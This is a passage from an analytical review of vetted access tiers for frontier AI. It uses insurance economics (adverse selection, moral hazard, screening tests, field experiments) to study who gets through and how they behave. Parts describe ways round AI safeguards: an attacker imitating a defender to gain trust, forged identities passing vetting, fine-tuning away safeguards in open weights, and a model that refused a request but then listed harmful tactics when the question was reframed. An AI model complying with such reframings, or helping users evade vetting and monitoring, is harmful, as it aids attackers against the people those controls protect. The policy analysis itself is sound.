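Better monitoring therefore changes both who applies and how approved users behave. The malicious applicant stays away once the probability of detection is above 0.425, and the approved user follows the rules once it is above 0.25. At a probability of 0.3, the approved user follows the rules but the malicious applicant still applies, so all the remaining misuse in this example comes from adverse selection. Stricter identity checks can deter only the malicious applicant, because the approved user never needs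 a false identity. With a detection probability of 0.1, a false identity would have to cost more than $16,000 to deter the applicant.

If misuse falls after a provider announces closer monitoring, dangerous people may have stopped applying, or the same users may be behaving better. Comparing misuse before and after the announcement only among users who had already joined rules out the first explanation, though some of those users may leave. Applicants may also choose a tier based on how they expect to use it, a pattern called selection on moral hazard.

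The calculation assumes that users keep their gains even if the provider catches them. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for deterring false reports in supply chains, also covers the case of a cheat who loses the gain if caught. The cheat's expected profit is then (1 − p) × gain − p × penalty, where p is the probability of detection. With this change, the malicious applicant stays away once p exceeds about 0.28, and the approved user obeys once it exceeds 0.2. This assumption is realistic for a fraudster whose bank can reverse a payment, but not for a thief who has already sold the stolen data.

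The assumed size of the penalty is more doubtful. An honest professional with a real name, an employer and a career can plausibly lose $40,000. Someone using a false identity may lose only the account and the $3,000 identity. If investigators cannot trace that person, even certain detection leaves a profit of $17,000, provided it comes after the harm. Monitoring therefore deters imposters much less than it deters genuine members, and it works better when identity checks are hard to fool. A user who thinks the provider reads nothing will also behave as though p were zero.

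Deterrence also depends on how visible the misuse is. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) studies competitors that train their own models on the outputs of an established one. In the model, the probability of detection depends on how much they copy, and a moderate penalty can stop the copying completely. This leaves users worse off because the established firm can keep its prices high. Many kinds of misuse need far less output than distillation. If detection becomes more likely with volume, an approved user who needs a single exploit is harder to deter than a competitor who needs millions of answers.

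### Head starts for vetted defenders

Several recent papers model whether a vetted tier helps the people it is meant to protect. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a provider that decides how many weeks of early access to a new AI model defenders get. A defender and an attacker then compete over up to three software flaws for 48 weeks. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. Each step's weekly probability of success depends on which AI model that side has, except that shipping a tested patch always takes one week.

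The main result is easy to check for a single flaw, because the average wait for a step is one divided by its weekly probability. Landolt and colleagues assume that with Claude Mythos Preview, the weekly probability is 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for writing an exploit, so an attacker needs about 7 weeks on average. A defender with the same model needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. If only the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker uses the older Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs almost 12 weeks and the defender usually finishes first.

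The full game gives the same result. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender is hardly better off. Giving the defender a 24-week head start brings the frequency back down to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates at random, some head start was the provider's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the model released.

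The recommended length of the head start is much less reliable than the direction of the effect. It falls from 24 weeks to 12 when the game has one flaw instead of two. The success rates come from five simulated experts, all running on a single language model. Landolt and colleagues also picked a value for the cost of delay from the range in which a limited head start is best, so that result is partly built in. Mozilla's experience gives some support to the basic idea. With early access to Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

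The defender in this game always makes its best effort, but a real organisation may waste its head start. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats that effort as a choice. A bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank has to repair what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw. Early access gives the bank time, and liability for the harm from a breach gives it a reason to use that time. A vetted user that wastes its early access is also a case of moral hazard, through neglect rather than misuse.

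Full liability is not always best. An attacker who expects the bank to make repairs will hurry, so the bank's extra spending on defence can exceed the harm it prevents. A long enough head start removes the problem because the bank can make repairs while the attacker has no access. If delaying general release is costly, a shorter head start with partial liability may be better. Gans derives these results for a bank whose initial exposure is small, so they may not apply to an institution with decades of neglected software.

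### Restrictions that slow the wrong people

Both models assume the attacker cannot get a comparable tool during the head start. Commey (2026) drops that assumption in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* and asks how quickly different groups of attackers and defenders find substitutes when a provider withholds a model. Sophisticated attackers can steal the model, train a copy on its outputs, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign competitor's model. Ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, have fewer options. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is cheap and easy to obtain.

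In the model, each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment. If a group does so at an average rate of λ per year, the probability that it has one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). A restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when the attackers' λ is higher. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give these figures after one year:

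| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Has a substitute after one year | Extra access from public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Ordinary defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | No route to one | 0% | 100 points |

Public release would help defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it would help opportunistic attackers most. The case for restricting a model therefore depends heavily on how much harm those opportunists would do with it. It also depends on who gets early access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for Mythos Preview, left out the independent researchers who report flaws through bug bounty platforms. They had to work with considerably weaker tools.

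Commey also calculates the probability that vetted defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the probability is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With a one-year head start, defenders who take an average of five months to finish (μ = 2.5) succeed about 70 percent of the time against attackers who take an average of just over a year (λ = 0.95). If the defenders take an average of two years (μ = 0.5) and the attackers three months (λ = 4), the defenders succeed 11 percent of the time. A longer head start would not raise that above one in nine, because the attackers usually finish first, so the length of a head start is a poor measure of its value.

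Commey calculated the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, a head start for defenders before release in 31.3 percent, permanent controlled access in 18.3 percent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access was best in only 7.7 percent of cases under a narrower range of assumptions, and in 32.3 percent under a wider one. It did best when opportunistic misuse was most harmful.

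The model has a more basic weakness for anyone studying vetted tiers, because it can't separate the effect of vetting from the effect of monitoring. Commey assumes that opportunistic misuse under controlled access costs 4 percent of what it would cost after a minimally restricted release. That one number covers both the people whom vetting keeps out and the people whom monitoring restrains. The model also leaves out leaks by vetted users. A provider that based its policy on this model would be assuming, rather than measuring, whether its own members misuse the tool.

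### Advice that attackers can use too

A provider could avoid vetting users if its model could give answers that help defenders without helping attackers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) shows the difficulty with a small test. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but when the user claimed to expect such treatment and asked how to recognise it, the model listed tactics and gave examples.

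They then prove that the problem is general, at least for contests in which one side's loss is the other side's gain. No adviser that gives everyone the same advice can always tell the defender the best strategy while keeping the attacker from working out theirs, even in only some contests. In almost all such contests, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can easily calculate the attacker's. The proof assumes that the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender.

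The benefit of vetting can be illustrated with a game in which a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure. A player who finds it alone gets 1, and if both choose the same place, each gets 1/2. Without advice, each player gets 1/2 on average. If a provider tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender always finds it and shares it half the time, for an average of 3/4. If the provider tells both players, they go to the same place and each gets 1/2. If the provider mistakenly admits the attacker in a fraction e of cases, the defender's average is 3/4 − e/4, so occasional vetting errors reduce the benefit of exclusive advice without removing it.

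The theorem rules out only the best possible help, and an adviser can still sometimes do well by choosing which facts to publish. In another example by Mattsson and colleagues, the defender averages 1/2 if the adviser tells everyone everything, and 3/4 if the adviser announces only the facts that favour the defender. A software company does something similar when it ships a fix without explaining the flaw, though skilled attackers can often work out the flaw from the fix.

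Mattsson and colleagues mention vetting as one way for an adviser to learn whom it is advising, but note that an attacker can imitate a defender for several conversations to get valuable advice later. Whether a good record distinguishes defenders from attackers depends on how much money and effort the imitation takes, which is the screening condition again. The theorem also assumes a single contest between two people with completely opposed interests, and an adviser with unlimited knowledge or computing power. Real defenders face many attackers with varied aims, so the theorem is better evidence that the problem cannot disappear entirely than of how serious it is.

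### Who chooses a constrained AI

Choosing a tool with fewer safeguards might reveal something about the user. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who pick an AI to act for them in dealings with strangers. Each dealing is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides do well if they cooperate but each does better by cheating a partner who cooperates. One AI can only cooperate, and the other leaves its user free to cheat. Some people are selfish, and others are willing to cooperate if they expect the same in return. Each side can see which AI the other chose.

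In the basic model, selfish people never choose the constrained AI, because it would take away their chance to cheat. Some cooperative people choose it to prove that they can be trusted. With Ao and Wu's illustrative payoffs, about 53 percent of cooperative people choose the constrained AI when they make up 30 percent of the population. Selfish people then make up 70 percent of the population but 83 percent of the users of the unconstrained AI. A provider looking only at the unconstrained tier would see a more selfish group than the population as a whole, even though access had not made anyone more selfish.

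Access also affects behaviour in this model. Cooperative people who keep the unconstrained AI cheat when they meet another user of it, because they expect the other person to cheat and fear being the only honest party. They would have cooperated if they had used the constrained AI. Part of the cheating in the unconstrained tier is therefore an access effect.

The constrained AI loses its users over time. Selfish people earn more by exploiting those who cannot retaliate, and Ao and Wu assume that the preferences of higher earners spread through the population. The share of cooperative people falls to one sixth, and by then nobody chooses the constrained AI. Letting people refuse to deal with users of the unconstrained AI can improve the outcome, since everyone may then adopt the constrained one. But the model still allows outcomes in which selfish people do better than others.

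This model is useful mainly for settings in which AI agents deal with each other and can check each other's rules. Break-ins are different because the victim cannot refuse to deal with the attacker. The model also leaves out vetting, prices and penalties, so it shows who would choose an unconstrained tool if anyone could have it. Many honest security professionals need fewer safeguards for their work. The model omits this motive, so the real unconstrained tier should contain more honest people than these figures imply.

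### The case for access controls and the reply

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues for vetted tiers because requests don't reliably reveal a user's intent. Honest and dangerous users can send the same question about a virus, and either can invent a reassuring story. Wybitul proposes answering such questions only for users with suitable credentials. For moderate risks, an identity check costing less than $2 per user would be enough, mostly because it leaves a trail for investigators and discourages abuse. For high risks, the user would need a professional certificate, such as a licence to handle dangerous pathogens.

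The scheme would also make it harder to split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, because the pieces would require credentials too. The burden on ordinary users looks small, since Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) generalizes the idea into a rule that narrows access and adds conditions as a system becomes more capable and more dangerous.

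Wybitul argues that letting verified users make requests that are currently refused can only help, since a legitimate user can either verify or accept the refusal as before. That is true for legitimate users, but it is true for everyone else only if the test keeps out nearly all adversaries, and a cheap identity check does not establish that. The $2 cost of checking an honest person does not measure what a dishonest person would pay to pass, which is the amount that matters for safety.

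The usual reply is that determined attackers will go around the controls. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as a sign that they no longer believe powerful offensive AI can be limited to benign users. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that anyone with a model's weights can use further training to remove its safeguards with little computing power. Strict controls may also push defenders toward open-weight models. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) gives the example of a model that avoids every topic related to children and so blocks child safety experts along with abusers.

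In the screening condition, V is the value the higher tier adds over the applicant's best alternative. Suppose the tier would bring an extortionist $20,000, but an open-weight model would already bring $18,000. The tier adds only $2,000, less than the $3,000 a false identity costs, so the extortionist doesn't apply. Screening has kept the extortionist out and the tier's misuse rate low, but the extortion continues with the open-weight model. A low misuse rate in a vetted tier is therefore weak evidence that the tier prevents harm.

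Controls prevent more misuse when attackers lack a good substitute. Attackers may lack one because they are opportunists who cannot set up an open-weight model, or because the restricted model is far ahead of everything else. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that independent evaluators found Mythos Preview far better than the strongest public models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But a large gap also means that a skilled attacker would gain more by getting in. The provider therefore has the most reason to strengthen its checks just after releasing a model with no close rival, when a forged application or a stolen account is most valuable.

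## Statistical tests on records of choices and outcomes

Economic models of access have to assume how often members of a vetted tier misuse it. A provider could try to estimate this from its own records, which show each account's tier, what the provider knew about the user and any misuse it later noticed. Insurers hold similar records, and economists have spent decades developing methods for drawing conclusions from them. *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance* (Chiappori, 1999) explains that car insurance suits this work because companies sell standard contracts, keep what they know about each customer on file, record accidents precisely and often have data on millions of policies. The methods carry over to access tiers with some adjustment. The AI figures below are invented to show the reasoning, except those from Anthropic's records of how people use its coding agent.

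### Unexplained choices and unexplained misuse

If adverse selection is at work, then among users who look identical to the provider, those who choose the higher tier should misuse the system more. The standard test of this prediction uses two linked equations for each user:

y = 1 if Xβ + ε > 0, and 0 otherwise

z = 1 if Xγ + η > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here y is 1 if the user chose the higher tier, and z is 1 if the user misused the system. X lists everything the provider knew about the user, such as country, employer and professional certificates. The weights β and γ measure how well each item predicts the choice and the misuse. The terms ε and η stand for everything else that affects the choice and the misuse. The equations are called probits when ε and η follow a normal distribution.

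The researcher estimates the correlation between ε and η. If it is positive, users who chose the higher tier for reasons the provider couldn't see were also more likely to misuse it, again for reasons the provider couldn't see. If it is zero, a user's tier doesn't help predict their conduct once X is known.

Chiappori and Salanié (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, developed this test and applied it to French drivers, who could buy comprehensive cover or only the liability cover that pays for harm to others. They studied inexperienced drivers because insurers set prices partly by past accidents, which are hard to handle statistically, and new drivers have no such history. Controlling for a large number of characteristics, they tested for a correlation between cover and accidents in three ways. They estimated the equations for cover and accidents separately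 and compared the unexplained parts, then estimated both equations together, and finally compared drivers with identical profiles without using the equations. None of the tests could reject a correlation of zero, meaning that drivers with more cover did not have detectably more accidents than similar drivers with less.

The comparison of identical profiles is the easiest of the three to apply to an AI provider. Suppose 2,000 accounts belong to small security firms in one country, all with the same certificates:

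| | Misused the system | Did not | Misuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tier | 10 | 490 | 2.0% |
| General tier | 15 | 1,485 | 1.0% |

If tier and misuse were unrelated, we would expect 6.25 misusing accounts in the higher tier and 18.75 in the general tier. The chi-squared statistic adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the four cells and comes to about 3.0. The usual threshold for rejecting chance is 3.84, so the provider could not rule out chance even though the higher tier's rate is twice as high. With five times as many accounts in the same proportions, the statistic would be about 15, which would be strong evidence. Car accidents are common enough for this test to work well on an insurer's files. A provider that has caught a few dozen misusers, spread over many profiles, may find no correlation because it has too few cases.

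### What the researcher has to know

The test can mislead if it doesn't control for everything the provider knows about its users. Suppose organisations misuse a system at a rate of 0.2 percent and individuals at 1 percent, whichever tier they are in. The higher tier has 9,000 organisations and 1,000 individuals, and the general tier has 1,000 organisations and 9,000 individuals. The misuse rate is then 0.28 percent in the higher tier and 0.92 percent in the general tier. A researcher who doesn't know which accounts belong to organisations would wrongly conclude that users have information about their own conduct that the provider lacks. The whole difference comes from account type, which the provider knows.

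An early study of car insurance probably made this kind of mistake. Chiappori describes how Puelz and Snow, using data from an insurer in the US state of Georgia, found in 1994 that drivers who chose better cover had more accidents. Dionne, Gouriéroux and Vanasse later added to this kind of analysis a prediction of each driver's accident risk based only on what the insurer already knew. The prediction was strongly related to the choice of cover, and once it was included, whether the driver had actually had an accident was no longer related to that choice. The earlier equation had been too simple to capture everything the insurer knew, so some of that information looked like something only the drivers knew.

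A user joins a vetted tier only if the provider agrees, a complication that car insurance mostly lacks. If a reviewer rejects an applicant after an uneasy phone call and writes nothing down, ε includes both the reviewer's hunch and the user's own motives. To separate the two, the provider would need to record every application, including the rejected ones, with the reviewer's reasons.

The test also has to measure the same outcome in both tiers. Insurers see claims rather than accidents, and a customer with a high deductible (the part of a loss the customer pays) won't report a small dent. Customers with less cover therefore look safer than they are. Cohen and Siegelman describe the remedy of counting only losses that customers with either policy could have claimed for. An AI provider that watches one tier more closely than another has a similar problem, and could compare only misuse that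 it would notice in both.

Chiappori argues that a finding of no correlation is fairly trustworthy, because a badly specified equation can easily create a correlation but would hide a real one only if its error were just the right size in the opposite direction. But the French result does not hold for all car insurance data, since Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues later found a positive correlation in a French dataset (*Asymmetric information in insurance*). *Testing Contract Theory* (Chiappori and Salanié, 2002) reports the strongest evidence of selection for annuities, which pay an income for life. Annuity buyers live longer than other people of the same age and sex. Cohen and Siegelman conclude that researchers should expect the correlation in some markets and groups of policies and not in others. A result for one provider's cybersecurity tier may therefore not hold for its biology tier.

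### Which way the cause runs

A positive correlation shows that riskier people are in the higher tier, but not why they are riskier. Chiappori describes moral hazard as nearly the same as adverse selection, with the causality reversed. In both cases the insurer sees more accidents among the better-covered drivers.

The equations show where the ambiguity arises. If access itself changes conduct, the misuse equation should contain another term:

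z = 1 if Xγ + δy + η > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here δ measures how much being in the higher tier increases a user's tendency towards misuse. The correlation test leaves this term out, so the effect of access ends up in the unexplained part of misuse. That part then correlates with tier choice even if users of the two tiers were equally dangerous before they had access. A researcher can try to estimate δ and the hidden correlation together, but the estimates depend heavily on the assumed form of the equations unless some factor affects which tier people are in without otherwise affecting misuse.

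Selection and moral hazard sometimes predict opposite results. Under the French system, young drivers whose parents have good records can get a discount that also makes an accident less costly to them. Moral hazard would make these drivers less careful, so they would have more accidents. But if children inherit or learn their parents' driving habits, the discount goes to better drivers, who should have fewer. Chiappori and Salanié found that the drivers with the discount had slightly fewer accidents. Selection therefore had the larger effect, although there could still have been some moral hazard.

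An AI provider could look for a similar privilege. For example, long-standing customers might get a warning for a first violation while everyone else loses access. The long-standing customers should break the rules more often than others if leniency makes people careless, and less often if they are simply more trustworthy. The comparison would show which effect is larger but not the size of either.

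### Safe and dangerous users who cancel out

People may be using private information to choose insurance even when coverage and risk are uncorrelated. Long-term care insurance pays for help with daily living, including nursing homes. Its customers are no more likely to enter a nursing home than similar people without it. But *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (Finkelstein and McGarry, 2006) found that people's own estimates of their chance of entering a nursing home predicted who would enter one, even after allowing for what an insurer would know. People who thought their chances were high were also more likely to buy the insurance.

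In the working paper *Private Information and its Effect on Market Equilibrium*, Finkelstein and McGarry found that more cautious people held this insurance more often than others did, yet fewer of them went into a nursing home. These lower-risk buyers roughly offset the buyers who privately knew they were higher risks than insurers expected, so the correlation between having the insurance and entering a nursing home disappeared.

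A vetted tier could contain the same mixture. Suppose the general tier has a misuse rate of 0.2 percent. The higher tier has 10,000 users whom the provider cannot tell apart. Of these, 9,000 belong to careful security teams that misuse the system at a rate of 0.1 percent. The other 1,000 joined with bad intentions, and 1.1 percent of them act on those intentions. Misuse therefore comes from 9 of the careful users and 11 of the others, so the higher tier's misuse rate is also 0.2 percent and the test shows no correlation between tier and misuse. But if the provider could identify the 1,000, it could remove more than half of the tier's misuse by excluding them.

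To find such groups, the provider needs a measure of risk or caution that its vetting does not already use. Finkelstein and McGarry could ask people about their health prospects because respondents had little reason to lie, but nobody would trust an applicant's estimate of their own chance of committing fraud. Habits are more promising measures. For example, a provider could check whether users who switched on strong login protection before it was compulsory were more likely to seek the higher tier and less likely to misuse it.

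Facts from before the user gained access have a further advantage, because the access cannot have caused them. A study of British annuities cited by Cohen and Siegelman found that a customer's address helped predict how long the customer would live, although insurers did not use it to set prices. It also found signs that customers' choices of annuity varied with this unused information. A provider could run the same test on how users paid or how long they had been customers, if it ignored these facts when deciding whom to admit. If such a fact predicts both the choice of tier and later misuse, at least part of the gap in misuse between tiers is due to selection.

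de Meza and Webb (2017), in *False diagnoses*, raise a more basic objection to treating a zero correlation as proof that nothing is hidden. Under standard assumptions, if insurers knew as much as their customers, everyone would buy full cover, so there would be no customers with less cover to compare. The cost of processing claims could explain why some people buy less, but de Meza and Webb show that the existing tests then fail. The puzzle is milder for AI tiers, because two similar-looking firms may simply do different work. But that difference in their work is also something the provider cannot see, and it may well be related to misuse.

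### Changing what it takes to join

Selection can be measured directly if the cost of joining changes while everything inside the tier stays the same. Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen (2010) developed this approach for insurance in *Estimating Welfare in Insurance Markets Using Variation in Prices*. When the price of a policy varies for reasons unrelated to customers' health, researchers can measure demand from the number of buyers at each price and compare the average cost of covering them. If the average cost changes with the number of buyers, different kinds of people are joining at different prices. Moral hazard cannot explain the change, because buyers get the same cover at every price.

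For an AI tier, the effort of applying can take the place of a price. Suppose a provider tries two applications, one with a longer form and more supporting documents than the other. Both lead to the same models, safeguards and monitoring.

| | Light application | Heavier application | Joined only under the light one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Misuse rate | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
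| Misusing accounts | 90 | 30 | 60 |

The provider observes the first two columns and works out the third:

misuse rate of those who dropped out = (90 − 30) / (10,000 − 6,000) = 1.5%

Because the terms inside the tier are the same, the fall from 0.9 to 0.5 percent comes from a change in who joined. Users who gave up on the heavier application were three times as likely to misuse the tool as those who persisted. It produced advantageous selection, since safer people were more willing to put up with it.

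A fee could instead drive away honest users at a higher rate than misusers. Suppose a new fee also reduced the tier from 10,000 users to 6,000, but the misuse rate rose from 0.9 to 1.2 percent. The number of misusers would have fallen from 90 to 72, so 18 of the 4,000 users who left, or 0.45 percent, would have been misusers. Healthy people similarly leave first when the price of health insurance rises. A provider can use this test to learn which of its hurdles deter dangerous users and which mainly deter honest ones.

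The calculation assumes that the people who faced the two application forms were alike, which is doubtful if the provider introduced the heavier form in the same month as a more powerful model. Assigning the forms at random is the surest way to avoid this problem. The calculation also assumes that nobody joins because the application is heavier, although a few security firms might value a tier more if it is harder to enter.

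The extra burden must also not affect behaviour after approval. A longer form probably meets this condition. A passport check may not, because users who know that the provider has their real name have more to lose by breaking the rules. If misuse falls after a provider introduces passport checks, part of the fall could come from the same people behaving better. The best hurdles for this test are therefore tedious ones with no lasting effect on users, such as waiting times, though a provider may be more interested in evaluating other hurdles.

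The small counts make this result imprecise. If the 90 and the 30 come from separate groups of applicants and vary as counts of rare events usually do, the difference of 60 has a margin of error of about 22, so the misuse rate among people who dropped out could be from about 1 to 2 percent. That is still clearly above 0.5 percent, but a provider with a tenth as many users could not draw the same conclusion.

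Even strong evidence of selection does not show that the hurdle is worthwhile. Of the 4,000 people who gave up, 3,940 would not have misused the tool, about 66 for each person who would have. The other 60 may also carry on in the general tier or with another company's model. Einav and colleagues found adverse selection in health insurance at one company but estimated that it caused only a small loss to the people involved. A provider may likewise find that its application form attracts the wrong people but that this matters little.

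### Following the same people over time

Researchers can use records that cover several years to compare the same person's conduct over time. Someone who was reckless last year will probably be reckless this year, whatever the terms of their policy. If their conduct changes after an event that alters their incentives, the change is evidence of moral hazard.

In 2003 the economists Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet used French car insurance to look for such changes. A driver who causes an accident pays 25 percent more the following year, and one who doesn't pays 5 percent less. Because the increase is a percentage, each claim makes the next one more expensive. For a driver paying €400, a first claim adds €100 and a second adds 25 percent of €500, or €125. Drivers who respond to incentives should therefore be more careful after a claim.

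Simply counting later accidents would not reveal this. Drivers who have just had an accident are riskier on average than those who have not, so they will have more accidents in the future even if every one of them has become more careful. To get around the problem, a researcher can look only at drivers with exactly one claim during the year and ask when it happened. If a driver's risk stays constant, the claim is equally likely to fall at any time of the year, and this is as true of reckless drivers as of careful ones. Now suppose that a driver has claims at a rate of λ per year before the first claim and μ afterwards. With t running from 0 at the start of the year to 1 at the end, the probability that the only claim falls at time t is proportional to

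e^(−(λ − μ)t)

If drivers are more careful after a claim, μ is smaller than λ and the expression falls as t rises. Single claims then bunch towards the start of the year, because a driver who has an early accident drives carefully for the rest of the year and is less likely to have another. Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet found no evidence of moral hazard in the French data. *Adverse selection and moral hazard in insurance* (Abbring, Chiappori and colleagues, 2005) examines more generally when records over time can separate the two.

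A provider could use warnings in the same way. Suppose it warns a user after a first violation and closes the account after a second, so the second carries a much harsher penalty. If warnings make no difference, then among 200 accounts with exactly one violation in their first year, about 100 should have had it in the first six months. If 130 did, that would suggest warned users behave better, because chance would almost never produce so uneven a split. The provider would have to monitor warned accounts no more closely than others, because closer monitoring would catch more second violations and hide the improvement. It would also have to rule out other reasons for early violations, such as new users not having read the rules yet.

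A simpler test compares each user's conduct before and after joining a higher tier, but the timing can mislead because people often apply when something in their life has changed. A security tester who has just won a contract and a thief who has just chosen a victim will both send riskier requests after approval, and both would have tried to without it. A rise in misuse after approval is therefore better evidence of moral hazard when the user did not choose the date, for example because an employer enrolled its whole staff.

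### Do experienced users become less careful?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users' supervision of the AI tool Claude Code, rather than their misuse of it, varies with experience. Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action unless the user chose to approve everything automatically. Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

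Anthropic reads the gradual rise as a sign that users steadily come to trust the agent. In insurance terms, this would be a kind of moral hazard, in which people take less care with each action the longer they have used the agent. But the figures group sessions by how experienced the user was at the time, and many people who try a new tool soon stop using it, so the most experienced group contains only the people who stayed.

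Automatic approval could become more common with experience because the people who use it are more likely to stay. Suppose that 1,000 people start using the agent, and 200 of them always approve everything automatically while 800 never do. If 100 of the 200 and 150 of the 800 reach 750 sessions, automatic approval rises from 20 percent of new users to 40 percent of those who remain, although nobody has become more trusting. This requires the people who approve automatically to be nearly three times as likely to stay. That difference is large but not absurd, since automatic approval lets a person run more sessions with less effort. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its results on 18 February must have averaged about five a day, so this was an unusually committed group.

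The provider could settle the question by checking what the heaviest users did when they were new. If people who reached 750 sessions had approved everything automatically in 20 percent of their first 50, their behavior changed. If the figure was already 40 percent, the rise comes from who stayed. Anthropic can make this comparison because it can link a user's sessions in Claude Code. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. That sample is good for describing typical use, but an average of 1.7 sessions per person is too few to show how individuals change.

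Even if the same people did change, they may not have become careless. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking each action and instead intervene when something goes wrong. It also notes that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing a default setting they never liked.

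The tool was improving over the same months. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Users therefore had a better product by their 750th session than at their first, and it is sensible to supervise a more reliable agent less closely. A researcher could separate the effect of experience from that of improvement by comparing new and experienced users during the same week.

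Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares manual approval with auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action in place of the user. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users still had to choose auto mode at the time, so those who did may have been more skilled or may have used it for safer projects. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of session in each mode. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans have started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another default, so a rise in automatic approval after that date is weaker evidence of users' trust than the earlier rise.

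### Choosing a tier for what it allows

Access would change some people's behavior more than others', and some people may choose a tier with that in mind, which is selection on moral hazard. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2013) studied this in *Selection on Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, using several years of records on one firm's employees. They estimated a model of which health plan each employee chose and how much medical care the employee then used. Employees differed in how much more care they used when they had more cover, and those who expected a larger increase tended to choose more generous plans.

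Suppose a person has no plan to commit fraud and never would under ordinary safeguards, because the refusals would deter them. They know they would give in to temptation without the refusals, and the higher tier attracts them partly for that reason. A perfect check of their past conduct would find no fraud. They have selected themselves into the tier, but access still causes the fraud.

Such people complicate the test that changes the application. In the earlier example, those who dropped out under the heavier form had a misuse rate of 1.5 percent while in the tier. Some may be committed criminals who will offend anywhere, and others may misbehave only with higher access. The test shows that different people joined, but not what those who stayed away would have done in the general tier.

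The pattern also affects forecasts of what a new rule will achieve. Einav and colleagues found that forecasts ignoring it can overstate how much an employer would save by offering a high-deductible plan, because the employees who choose such a plan tend to be those whose use of care would change little.

An AI provider could make the same mistake with optional monitoring. Suppose a relaxed tier with little monitoring has 10,000 users. Half have a misuse rate of 0.1 percent with or without close monitoring. The other half have a rate of 0.1 percent with close monitoring and 0.9 percent without it. Closely monitoring everyone would reduce the number of misusing accounts from 50 to 10, an average reduction of 0.4 percentage points. The provider then offers a discount to anyone who accepts close monitoring, and 5,000 people take it. Based on the average, the provider expects 20 fewer misusing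 accounts. But the people who accept are mostly those who neither misuse the tool nor feel tempted to. If all 5,000 come from the first half, misuse does not fall at all, and the provider has paid to monitor the users who least needed it.

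## Field experiments that vary the offer and the terms separately

Researchers can rarely separate selection cleanly from moral hazard using past records, because the terms that attracted each user also shaped what the user did afterwards. An experimenter can separate the two by advertising one set of terms and then, after people have accepted, giving some of them a different set. The advertised terms determine who joins, so the later change can affect only how members behave.

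### A lender that changed its rates after people applied

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, ran such an experiment with one of South Africa's largest micro-lenders, a company that made small loans without collateral at about 200 percent a year. The median loan was 1,000 rand, then about $150, or roughly a third of the median borrower's monthly income. In 2003 the lender posted offers to 57,533 former customers with good repayment records. For each customer, the experimenters drew three things at random:

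- The offer rate was the interest rate printed in the letter. It ranged from 3.25 percent a month up to the customer's normal rate, which was 11.75 percent for most of the lender's clients.
- The contract rate was the rate the borrower actually paid. It was lower than the offer rate for 41 percent of borrowers and never higher.
- The reward was a promise that the borrower would keep the contract rate on any new loan for a year, as long as they stayed in good standing. About 47 percent got this promise, and the others would go back to their normal rate after one loan.

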